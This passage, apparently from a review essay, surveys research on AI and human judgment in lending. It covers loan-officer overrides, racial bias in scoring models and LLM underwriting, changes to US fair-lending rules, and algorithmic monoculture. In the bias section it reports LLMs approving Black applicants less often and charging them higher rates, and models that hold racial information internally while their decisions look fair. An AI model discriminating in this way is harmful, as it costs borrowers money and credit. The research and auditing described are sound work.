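Reviewers can also change the price of a loan instead of reversing the decision. The US lending platform LendingClub set interest rates by algorithm and selected some borrowers at random for human verification. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) used data from 2007 to 2020 to compare borrowers whom a person had checked with unchecked borrowers who had identical recorded credit profiles. The checked borrowers paid significantly higher rates, and the size of the increase helped to predict default even after accounting for the algorithm's own rate.

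A higher interest rate might itself cause defaults by making the loan harder to repay. To test whether reviewers had caused defaults this way or had identified riskier borrowers, the researchers used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding, which could have moved rates for reasons unrelated to individual borrowers. They concluded that reviewers had mostly detected extra risk.

Such information is useful to a lender even when it doesn't lead to a refusal. If a reviewer learns that an applicant has a 13% chance of default instead of 10%, the expected return on the $10,000 loan changes from a $120 profit to an $84 loss. The lender could still break even by charging enough to earn about $897 if the borrower repays. However, reviewers at LendingClub may have made some borrowers pay more simply out of caution. The researchers suggest that reviewers worried about being blamed for losses or were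 unsure how far to trust the algorithm.

Woo and colleagues argue that reviewers processed the same information differently from the algorithm. Checking a borrower can also reveal new facts. An article on Harvard's D3 website describes LendingClub staff contacting employers to confirm that borrowers had jobs. It cites a 2010 case study in which half of the pre-approved borrowers who needed verification dropped out because they did not respond or sent too little information.

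Dropouts on that scale would weaken the comparison, because the borrowers who stayed may differ from unchecked borrowers with the same profile. They could be safer because they proved their income, or riskier because they found no other lender. Selecting borrowers for verification at random does not solve this problem if people leave afterwards.

### Better advice or more persuasive advice

A reviewer can make people more willing to follow a recommendation without making it more accurate. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) measured the two effects separately at a large German savings bank that was considering personal loans as an investment for its customers. Twenty-seven bankers each judged ten loans, first alone and then after seeing an AI's risk rating, and had the final say over the advice.

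The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's 30% of the time and were three percentage points less accurate, a difference small enough to be chance. Their changes therefore did not clearly improve or harm the advice, although a test with only 27 bankers could easily miss a modest effect.

The researchers then gave 130 bank customers €100 to invest in each of ten loans. Customers first decided alone, then received advice from either the AI or a banker working with the AI. On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers still followed it more often when a banker was involved (79% of the time) than when it came from the AI alone (68%).

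A third group received the joint advice but wasn't told that the banker had used an AI, and followed it about as often as the group that was told. Customers therefore don't seem to have thought that a banker and an AI together would be more accurate than either alone. A follow-up online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement increased emotional trust, particularly when the investment felt uncertain.

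This trust benefited customers because seven of the ten recommendations from each source were correct. With worse advice, the same trust would have cost them money. The 11-point gap is a rough estimate, since the comparison of identical advice included only 87 customers, each of whom made four of the decisions. But the gap shows why a bank should not judge its reviewers by how readily customers accept their recommendations.

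### Why bail judges did worse

Evidence from US courts is much less favourable to human overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be rearrested and recommends release or detention, but the judges often override it.

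The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 out of 100 defendants, they compared those 70 with the 70 the algorithm rated safest, so a judge didn't look worse just for being more lenient than the algorithm. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, they compared strict and lenient judges. Researchers can compare strict and lenient loan officers in the same way.

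Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than random choice. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The contrast with lending comes partly from what the studies measured. Angelova and colleagues gave judges no credit for releasing more people, whereas Chen and colleagues credited loan officers with the profit from lending more. Officers in the Chinese study could therefore do well by lending more than the AI would have, even if they could not tell good borrowers from bad. If Chen and colleagues had held total lending fixed, the officers' average gain might have been smaller or negative.

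This cannot explain the slider experiment, in which lenders improved their results without lending more in total. A difference in information is a more plausible explanation there. Suppliers dealt regularly with their customers, and the suppliers' discretion helped only with companies about which the model had little data. Seeing the algorithm's reasons helped Wang and colleagues' evaluators limit their disagreement to promising cases.

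Judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, but most of them used it badly. In a survey, the more accurate judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Liu's loan officers similarly overreacted to a striking drop in cash flow.

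Incentives may also explain part of the difference. A lender can link an officer's pay to defaults, as the Zhejiang company eventually did. Elected judges answer to voters, who may notice one release with a terrible outcome more than a hundred unnecessary detentions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct rates changed little, so the extra scrutiny did not make the judges' use of the algorithm more effective.

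A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with the recommendations making leniency less risky for the judge. Similarly, a loan officer who approves a bad borrower on the model's advice has an excuse, while one who overrode the model does not. An officer's agreement with the model is therefore weak evidence that the officer thought it was right.

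The lending studies mostly report averages across reviewers, which could hide a split like the one among judges. If only one in ten of the Zhejiang officers were good at overriding the AI, that would be two or three people. In the bail study, the better judges had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A lender would therefore have trouble identifying the officers who override well from their job histories, and would do better to measure how their overrides turn out.

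A lender needs many overrides to tell whether an officer is skilled or lucky. Suppose an officer reverses 100 refusals on the $10,000 loan and nine of the borrowers default. The reversals made money, but the margin of error is nearly six percentage points either way, so the officer's true default rate could easily be above the 11.8% break-even point. The lender would need about 500 reversals with the same default rate to be reasonably sure of the officer's skill. An officer who reversed two refusals a week would take almost five years to make that many. The Zhejiang officers averaged about 470 each in the 2024 sample, so their employer could find out in little more than a year.

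## Whether automated screening reduces or adds discrimination

A lender can make money on its loans and still treat some groups of applicants worse than others. Automation could remove a loan officer's prejudice from the decision, but a biased model applies the same bias to every application the lender receives.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has long distinguished two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. An example is a loan officer who approves a white applicant but refuses a Black applicant with the same record, whether out of dislike or from a belief that Black borrowers default more often. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms one group, when the lender has no legitimate need for the rule or could meet that need about as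 well in a less harmful way.

Suppose a lender requires five years of credit history, and 80 of 100 white applicants meet the requirement but only 50 of 100 Black applicants do. The rule doesn't use race and may help predict default. But if two years of rent payments predicted default equally well, and 70 of the Black applicants could show them, the five-year rule would be hard to justify.

To test for disparate treatment, a researcher can change only the applicant's race and see whether the decision changes. The five-year rule would pass this test because it gives the same result for both versions of the file. To find disparate impact, the researcher has to compare results across groups and then judge the lender's reasons.

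### How bias gets into a model

A model that leaves out race can still use information connected with it. A postcode can act as a proxy, meaning a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait, and several weak proxies together can reveal more than any one of them alone. A proxy may also help predict risk. To check, a lender can remove the postcode and measure how much accuracy the model loses. If it loses almost none, the lender has little reason to keep the postcode.

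A model can also learn bias from past decisions. Suppose officers approved white applicants with up to an 11.8% chance of default, the break-even point on the $10,000 loan from earlier, but approved Black applicants only up to 6%. A model trained to copy the officers would learn the double standard. Training it on repayments would avoid this, and might even make Black borrowers look unusually safe, since only the safest got loans. But the selective-labels problem would remain. The officers wrongly refused Black applicants between 6% and 11.8%, so the model would have no repayment records for that group and its predictions about them would be guesses.

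Some groups have thinner or less reliable credit records, a problem Blattner and Nelson studied in 2021. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the applicants have a 5% chance of default and half have 21%, but only one group has good records. In that group, the lender can tell the halves apart and earns an average of $460 on each loan to the safer half. In the other group, everyone looks like a 13% risk. A loan at that risk loses $84 on average, so the lender refuses the whole group. The two groups are equally risky and the lender's estimates are right on average, but safe applicants with poor records can't get a loan. A more complex model would not help them unless the lender found better data, such as rent payments.

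Language models add a source of bias separate from the lender's own records. Cook and Kazinnik (2024), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, point out that LLMs learn from vast amounts of text containing racial prejudice, some of it from social media. Developers filter the text and train their models to avoid biased answers, but a bias that seldom appears in ordinary conversation may still affect a loan decision. An LLM may also have learned statistical links between race and credit, and treat race as a sign of risk, as a biased loan officer would.

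### How much of the gap recorded risk explains

In 2018 and 2019, US mortgage lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential data that lenders report to regulators to measure how much of this gap comes from disparate treatment. Black applicants' credit scores were on average over 40 points lower than white applicants', and both Black and Hispanic applicants tended to borrow more relative to what they had. The automated underwriting systems of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and two government loan programmes, which cannot use race or neighbourhood, also recommended approval less often for both groups.

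These differences in recorded risk explained most of the gap. Among applicants with similar credit scores, debts, down payments and automated recommendations, lenders refused Black applicants about 2 percentage points more often than white applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more often. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s, which also used detailed applicant data, found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

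Even the remaining 1 to 2 points may not all be disparate treatment. The race-blind systems also approved minority applicants less often than white applicants with the same recorded risks, so they must have used factors the researchers could not see, such as cash savings. Lenders that were strict with white applicants had larger unexplained gaps, while the most lenient lenders had almost none. Bhutta and colleagues infer that strict lenders apply tougher standards to those unseen factors, which fits their finding that strict lenders' loans generally performed better. But strict lenders also make more borderline refusals in which prejudice could play a part, so the pattern doesn't rule out bias.

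The study did not measure disparate impact. It treats a credit score as a fair measure of risk, although unequal treatment at work or in school may have lowered some applicants' scores. Many lenders also set stricter standards than the automated systems recommend, even on loans where the government bears most of the risk. Bhutta and colleagues note that these standards can affect minority applicants most and may not be entirely justified.

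One of their smaller findings was that lenders often attributed the extra refusals of minority applicants to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Some loan officers may give minority applicants less help with the paperwork. An AI agent that followed up on missing pay slips equally for every applicant could narrow this gap without estimating anybody's risk.

### Algorithms compared with loan officers

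Automated underwriting seems to narrow the racial gap in mortgage approvals but not in prices. In *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Hurtado and Sakong found that minority borrowers had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white borrowers, even at the same bank and with the same loan officer, but paid almost the same. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the gap in access was smaller and the gap in cost was slightly larger. Lenders that automate may differ in other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that automation caused either difference. Bhutta and colleagues found no clear evidence that unexplained refusals were less common at online lenders, where borrowers never meet anyone in person.

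Bartlett and co-authors reported in 2022 that online lenders using machine learning also charged minority borrowers higher rates. An algorithm can do this even when it estimates risk well. If it learns that borrowers in some neighbourhoods seldom compare offers, it can charge them more and lose few customers. Bhutta and colleagues estimated the unexplained difference in mortgage rates at only 1 basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers. That adds $1 to $2 to the monthly payment on a $200,000 loan.

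Loan pricing can be much less equal where the seller has more discretion. Butler and co-authors found that a minority borrower paid the same rate on a car loan as a similar white borrower whose credit score was about 37 points lower. A lender that moves from this kind of pricing to a scoring model has more room to make its rates fairer than a mortgage lender whose rates are already nearly equal.

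A more accurate model does not necessarily help every group. Suppose an old model gives a large set of applicants a 10% chance of default, and a better model splits them into people with a 5% chance and people with a 15% chance. If 60% of the white applicants but only 40% of the Black applicants are in the 5% group, and the lender prices by risk, most of the white borrowers will get a cheaper loan and most of the Black borrowers a more expensive one. But among applicants the old model refused, a better model can only add approvals, so the gap in refusals can shrink while the gap in prices grows.

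Using US mortgage data, Fuster and co-authors found in 2022 that machine learning could slightly reduce the gaps in refusal rates between groups, but that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from it.

People who review a model's recommendations can also add bias, or reduce it. US mortgage lenders don't always follow the automated systems, and whenever they depart from them they may treat some applicants differently. The least accurate bail judges relied more on race, but the well-informed microloan evaluators showed less gender bias.

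### Race in the prompt

Scoring models and LLMs need separate tests, because a lender can inspect the inputs to a scoring model but not everything an LLM has learned. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications, with the applicant labelled Black or white and a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They asked LLMs whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. If the answers differed between two versions of an application with the same credit score, the difference had to come from the race label.

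GPT-4 Turbo, the main model in the experiment, recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants and suggested interest rates 35 basis points higher. A credit score 61 points higher raised the chance of approval by 4.3 percentage points, so labeling an applicant as Black had the same effect as lowering their score by about 120 points. Across the models tested, Black applicants needed scores about 52 points higher on average for the same chance of approval. These score equivalents depend on how much weight a model gives to credit scores as well as to race. If a model gives credit scores very little weight, offsetting even a small racial gap takes a very large difference in scores.

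All eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, but their approval decisions differed considerably. Meta's Llama 3 models approved almost everybody. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered only 74% of the requests about Black applicants, and often explained that a lending decision should not depend on race. When it did answer, its approval rate for Black applicants was still 9.8 percentage points lower.

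The gaps were larger for riskier applicants. At a credit score of 654, GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 13.3 percentage points less often and charged them 47 basis points more. On an average mortgage of $334,000, the higher rate adds about $99 a month, or $35,700 over 30 years.

A real lender would not give its software an applicant's race, so the researchers also tested names that most Americans associate with Black or white people, and cities with large or small Black populations. These produced much smaller gaps. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo with and without an instruction to be fair.

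| What the prompt contained | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest-rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 | 35 |
| Race stated, with an instruction to use no bias | No clear gap | 14 |
| Race stated, with an instruction to obey fair-lending law | About 2.6 | About 25 |
| Name only | 1.3 | 10 |
| City only | No clear gap | 6 |

The name and city results are also harder to interpret, because a name can suggest class as well as race, and cities differ in ways that affect a loan's risk. But the applications had the same income, debts and credit scores, so a lender would have to explain why a name should change the rate.

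The researchers then compared the LLM's rates with the outcomes of 1,000 real loans. When the prompt left out race, Black and white borrowers with similar risk factors got nearly the same rate. Stating the borrower's race added about 43 basis points for Black borrowers, according to conference slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026). Black borrowers in the sample fell behind on their payments about as often as white borrowers did, and nothing in the data justified the higher rates. The repayment comparison is imprecise, however, because about 10% of all borrowers fell behind and the margin of error on the racial difference was about eight percentage points either way.

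The experiment tested general models from April 2024 or earlier, with no training in underwriting. It is more useful as evidence that an LLM can be biased in a task where the law plainly forbids it than as a prediction of what a lender's agent would do today. The training data of leading LLMs includes the text of US fair-lending laws, but that did not prevent the gaps.

### Why an instruction to be fair may not be enough

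Telling GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias closed the racial approval gap at every credit score. It also lowered interest rates for white applicants by about 11 basis points, so the instruction changed more than the treatment of race. The researchers tested it on one model and only with prompts that stated the applicant's race. An instruction might do less when the model has to infer race from a name and address.

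Cook and Kazinnik worry that such instructions hide the bias without removing it. They tested open models from July 2024, whose internal workings researchers can examine, and found racial gaps larger than those in historical lending data. In one simple test, the model Mistral offered Black applicants with low credit scores higher interest rates than white applicants, even though it was more confident about approving the Black applicants. An audit of approvals alone would have missed the difference in rates.

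The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations during the decision to offset the influence of race. This reduced the gap in loan terms by a third on average, and by up to 70%, without making the model perform worse overall. The method requires access to the model's internals, which lenders don't have for most commercial models.

Anti-bias instructions may also work less well on realistic files. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) cites a hiring study by Karvonen and Marks in which anti-bias prompts worked in simple tests but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. A mortgage file has far more detail than the dozen lines in Bowen and colleagues' prompt. A lender should therefore test its instructions on complete files, including the names, addresses and employers that its agent will see.

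### Equal decisions from newer models

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested newer open models on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. It found no racial gap in approvals, and the models were equally confident about both versions. But the models still carried racial information internally, and the paper showed that this information could change decisions under some conditions.

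The equal approvals are a smaller improvement on the earlier results than they first appear, because the 52-point figure comes from prompts that stated the applicant's race. When only the applicant's name signalled race, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was 1.3 percentage points. Tripathy and Buckmann also asked only for a decision to approve or refuse. They did not ask for an interest rate, where Bowen and colleagues found the more persistent gap.

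Given the internal results, a lender can't assume that a model no longer contains information about race because it passed one test. The results don't establish that a lender using one of these models would discriminate in ordinary work. The lender should repeat the test after changing the model or its instructions, and should test loan prices as well as approvals.

### When a difference between groups is only noise

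An LLM can give different answers to the same question, so an auditor has to separate bias from random variation. One way is to score the same file twice and compare the difference with the spread in scores across groups. Morla and colleagues show that this comparison gives wrong results when there are more than two groups.

An auditor will overstate discrimination by comparing the gap between the highest and lowest results for six racial and gender groups with the gap between two runs of the same file. Random variation alone makes the gap among six results larger on average than the gap between two. For example, two fair dice differ by about 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six differ by about 4.1, because each extra die is another chance of an unusually high or low number.

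If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 1.128 standard deviations for two scores and 2.534 for six, about 2.25 times as large. A completely unbiased model would therefore seem to have a spread across six groups more than twice its own noise, if that noise were measured from two runs of the same file. The researchers made this mistake in an early draft, which reported a ratio of roughly 2.4 as evidence of substantial bias when nearly all of it was due to the number of groups. Comparing the six-group spread with the spread across six runs of the same file corrects the error.

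A further test checks whether the groups fall in a consistent order. It shuffles the group labels within each set of matching files many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce differences between group averages as large as the real ones. A model that consistently gives one group worse terms will fail this test even if each difference is small.

The lending part of the benchmark used 12 invented applicants, each presented under six names suggesting a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B decided whether to approve each loan and put its interest rate in one of five tiers. None of the ten lending tests showed any group doing consistently better or worse, although one, with Llama, had a spread 2.4 times what noise would produce. No group's approval rate fell below 80% of the highest group's, a warning level used in US employment law.

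With so few applicants, the tests could have missed a moderate bias. In the tests that ran each file three times, the researchers had about a 92% chance of detecting a difference 0.8 times the size of the model's run-to-run noise, but only a 48% chance of detecting one 0.5 times that size. Haiku approved 94% of the borderline applicants and 36% of those who were meant to be clear refusals, which left few opportunities for it to treat people differently. Llama's results are more informative because it approved 56% of the borderline applicants.

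The hiring tests, which used twice as many profiles, did find small differences in four cases. In all four, profiles with names suggesting white men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Bowen and colleagues found the opposite in lending, so a lender should not assume it knows in advance which group a model will disadvantage.

AgentFairBench tested each decision with a single request to a model. In one version the model could request more information but never received any, and in another it played the roles of two reviewers within a single answer. The results therefore don't cover an agent that works in several steps, such as searching for records, questioning the applicant and then deciding.

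Using several agents may create problems that a lender would miss by testing each agent separately instead of the complete system. Morla and colleagues cite a simulation of credit scoring by Madigan and co-authors in which a group of agents produced bias that the researchers could not trace to any single agent. Suppose one agent flags an applicant's short credit history as a source of uncertainty, and a second agent receives both the history and the flag and counts them as two separate warnings. Each step seems reasonable, but together they penalise short histories twice, which hurts groups that tend to have them.

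### What US credit law prohibits

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in consumer and business lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applies it through Regulation B, which recognised disparate impact from 1977 until a revised version took effect on July 21, 2026. The revised rule states that the Act does not cover disparate impact, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change.

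Disparate treatment remains illegal. The new rule also covers neutral-looking criteria if a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to help or harm a group. A lender that picks postcodes to keep out Black applicants still breaks the rule, but one whose model unintentionally relies on the same postcodes probably does not.

It is less clear how this applies to LLMs. If an LLM suggests a higher rate because an applicant has a name common among Black Americans, the applicant is treated worse because of race, though the lender may not have intended it. A lender that found the problem in testing and kept using the model would presumably have more trouble denying intent than one that never tested, which gives lenders a bad incentive to avoid testing.

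The new rule also gives lenders more freedom to choose whom they invite to apply. Regulation B used to cover any act or practice that would discourage people from applying because of a protected trait. It now covers only statements, including images, and encouraging one group no longer counts as discouraging another. If a lender's AI agent searches for promising borrowers but never contacts anyone in mostly Black neighbourhoods, the lender's approval figures could still look fair, because the people the agent passed over never applied.

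Federal regulators have also stopped looking for disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had dropped it from supervision and enforcement before the rule took effect, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* adds that the regulator of national banks removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed fair-lending examinations. Direct evidence of intent is hard to find in a scoring model, so an examiner would have to look at what its builders wrote and knew.

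Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading, and since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision they no longer have to defer to an agency's view of an unclear statute. The bureau argues that the wording of the Act matters more than decades of contrary practice. NCLC replies that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already recognised disparate impact under similar wording, and that Congress later amended the Act several times without objecting to that interpretation.

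Two lawsuits seek to overturn the changes. The National Fair Housing Alliance brought one in Washington, D.C., but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continued. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the other on October 29, 2026. NCLC, whose lawyers help represent these plaintiffs, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

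### Where disparate impact still counts

Mortgage applicants can also sue under the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans to buy, improve or borrow against a home. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the act allows disparate-impact claims. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on the subject, but the repeal would not overturn that ruling. A Black applicant who believes that a mortgage model's five-year history rule is unjustified can therefore still sue over its effects. Somebody refused a car loan under the same rule would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading or rely on state law.

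Every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, but not all of these laws cover disparate impact. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong protections. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders in a letter that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be illegal under state law. Maryland added protection against housing policies with discriminatory effects in May 2026.

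In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over its AI underwriting model. The state alleged that the model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. A college's default rate is a typical proxy because it may help predict whether a graduate will repay but also reflects who studied there.

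A lender that uses one model nationwide therefore still has good reason to test it for disparate impact, including on car loans and credit cards. If the model fails in Massachusetts, the lender can fix it everywhere or maintain a separate version for the states that object.

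## What happens when many funders rely on similar models

When many lenders rely on the same or similar models, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture, their mistakes are more likely to coincide. This can lead every lender to refuse the same applicant, or lead lenders to expand or cut their lending at the same time. People call both effects "herding", but a shared model that never changed would cause the first without causing any swing in total lending.

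### Refusal by every lender

Suppose five lenders each refuse 30% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given applicant is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If they share one model, the chance is 30%. Out of 10,000 applicants, about 24 would go without a loan if the lenders decided independently, compared with 3,000 if they shared a model.

Real lenders fall between making independent errors and sharing one model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures the overlap in errors by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if errors were independent. A ratio of 1 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance. The five lenders with one model have a ratio of about 123.

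Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that comparisons like this one assume different numbers of successful applicants in the two cases. Together, the independent lenders fund nearly everybody, while the lenders with a shared model fund 70%. If the five lenders have money for only 7,000 loans in total, 3,000 applicants miss out either way, though probably not the same 3,000. Hedden and Raghavan write mainly about hiring, where the number of jobs is roughly fixed, but they think lending is similar because creditors have a limited amount of money to lend.

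That describes a small credit union with limited deposits better than a mortgage lender that can sell its loans to Fannie Mae. The mortgage lender can fund everyone who meets its threshold, so a shared model would shut more people out.

Some of those people are bad risks, however. Suppose 100 people apply for the $10,000 loan from earlier, half with a 5% chance of default and half with a 15% chance, and each lender mistakenly refuses 10% of the safer half and approves 20% of the riskier half. If the lenders share one model, 45 safer and 10 riskier applicants get loans, and the lenders earn $18,500 in total. If five lenders decide independently, almost all the safer applicants get a loan, but so do about 34 of the riskier ones, because each of them needs only one lender to make a mistake. The total falls to about $15,600 because the 24 or so extra loans to riskier applicants lose money on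 average, and those losses exceed the profit from the five extra loans to safer applicants.

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that discrimination may be easier to detect when a single ranking explains the outcome across a market. But if five lenders share a model, a borrower's agent that discovers which phrases raise the score at one lender can use them at all five.

### How a more accurate model can make decisions worse

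Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than each firm's own evaluators and there are no unexpected economic shocks. In their main model, two firms take turns, in random order, to choose one candidate each from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The evaluators are less accurate than the algorithm, but their mistakes are independent.

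Suppose two lenders can each make one $10,000 loan, and three applicants have default risks of 5%, 8% and 10%. Their loans are worth an average of $460, $256 and $120, respectively. Each lender's officer mistakenly ranks the safest applicant last 20% of the time, while the algorithm does so only 5% of the time. If the first officer misses her, the second still has an 80% chance of finding her, so both officers miss her only 4% of the time. If the lenders share the algorithm, they make the same mistake, so both miss her 5% of the time. Together, the lenders earn an average of $702 with officers and $699 with the algorithm.

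Each lender still has a reason to adopt the model. When both lenders use loan officers, each averages $351. If one switches to the model alone, its average rises to $372 and its competitor's falls to $341. The competitor then switches too, and each ends up with just under $350.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove their result under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on a list must on average be better than the second choice on the same list. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it would leave them worse off overall. Many other algorithms would leave them better off. In the loan example, any algorithm that overlooked the safest applicant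 less than 4% of the time would do better than the two officers.

The losses in the examples are mostly small. The loss is about 4% in one example with three candidates, and in another with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard way of modelling errors, sharing a model makes no difference, and under another it can help. But in some constructed cases, sharing a model turned an overall gain into a loss.

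*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the damage monoculture can do in a hiring market and concludes that it does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan describe a related limit, under which the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by following their own interests, so a market could still lose up to half of its potential value. These models also assume that every firm fills all its positions, whereas a lender can reject all the remaining applicants and keep its money.

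### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 LLMs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Errors were more alike between models with the same developer or base architecture. They were also more alike between models that were individually more accurate, so the mistakes LLMs still make are becoming more similar as the models improve.

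A lender's decision to approve or refuse has only one wrong answer, so it matters most whether models fail on the same applicants. The paper reports similar results for agreement on questions that at least one of the two models got wrong, a measure closer to the lender's problem.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined deployed services that classify text, images and speech, and found that more people got a wrong result from every service than chance would predict. When one service improved, most of the benefit went to people whom another service already classified correctly.

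Overlapping failures don't prove that the systems were built alike, because some cases are hard for any system, such as a blurred photograph for an image model or an applicant with almost no credit history for a lender. Neither paper measured loan refusals, which would require tracking the same people's applications across lenders.

### How lenders come to tighten together

Suppose many car lenders buy their data from the same credit bureaus and their risk model from the same vendor. Missed payments rise, the vendor raises its risk estimates, and every lender's software starts refusing more people in the same week. Something like this can already happen in US mortgage lending, where lenders that follow Fannie Mae's recommendations change their standards whenever it does.

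Suppose the lender recovers $4,000 of the $10,000 loan by selling the car after a default, and so loses $6,000. The vendor raises every estimate by a fifth, so the model now rates an applicant with a 10% chance of default at 12%, just above the 11.8% break-even point. If only one lender used this model, the applicant could borrow elsewhere. When all lenders use it, fewer people can buy cars, and used-car prices fall. A 10% fall cuts the lender's recovery to $3,600 and the break-even point to 11.1%. Lenders then also refuse applicants rated at 11.5%, who would have qualified before prices fell.

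Existing borrowers suffer as well. Those who lose their jobs can no longer sell their cars for enough to clear their debts or find another lender to refinance them, so more of them default. The vendor's model learns from these defaults and raises its estimates of default risk again. In good years the same process can run in reverse, with easy credit pushing up prices and making loans look safer than they are.

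Some of this tightening would be sensible, since independent lenders with good models should also cut back if jobs are disappearing. A shared model adds to the damage when it overestimates the risk, because there may be no lender with a different view to keep lending to good applicants and support the price of cars.

### Whether AI agents follow the crowd

Funders can also make the same decisions because they copy one another, and this can be rational. Suppose an investor has private information that is right 70% of the time and suggests a company is a bad investment, but two earlier investors with equally good information both bought shares. Starting from even odds, the odds that the company is good are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, or a 70% chance. The investor should therefore still buy at the original price. The next investor is in the same position, so a long line of buyers may be following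 just two people. Copying becomes less attractive if each purchase raises the price.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a 2025 Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee ran herding experiments with LLMs and compared the results with earlier ones from human professionals. The models relied more than the professionals on private information and less on others' decisions. However, the LLMs did herd when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit in situations where following others was profitable.

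*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also points towards calmer markets. LLM traders usually kept prices near the asset's fundamental value, which is what its expected payouts justify, and seldom produced the booms and crashes common in experiments with people. But their final portfolios were more alike than people's. Agents can act alike because they reason alike, even if they don't copy each other, so a low rate of herding in the laboratory sense is only partly reassuring.

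The agents in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) behaved more like humans. They expected recent price trends to continue and showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell winning investments too early and hold on to losing ones. They also acted on their expectations more consistently than human investors do, with measurable effects on market stability. Changing the prompt could change this behaviour considerably. If a vendor wrote one prompt for all its customers, a bad instruction could affect all of them at once.

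*Machine Spirits* (2026) found large differences between LLMs when six agents traded over 50 periods, and suggests that earlier markets may have looked stable because they contained too few kinds of agent. It recreated an experiment in which the price depends on what participants expect. In a standard version, today's price is the average forecast for the next period plus the dividend, divided by one plus the interest rate. With a $3 dividend and 5% interest, the fundamental value is $60. If all six agents expect $80, the price becomes (80 + 3)/1.05, or about $79, which is close to their forecast but well above the fundamental value. If three expect $80 and three expect $40, their errors cancel and the price is $60.

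These experiments are about trading, where participants can watch prices move. Consumer lenders seldom see their competitors' decisions as they happen, so they have less chance to copy them. The results on how similarly the models reason are therefore more relevant to credit than the results on imitation.

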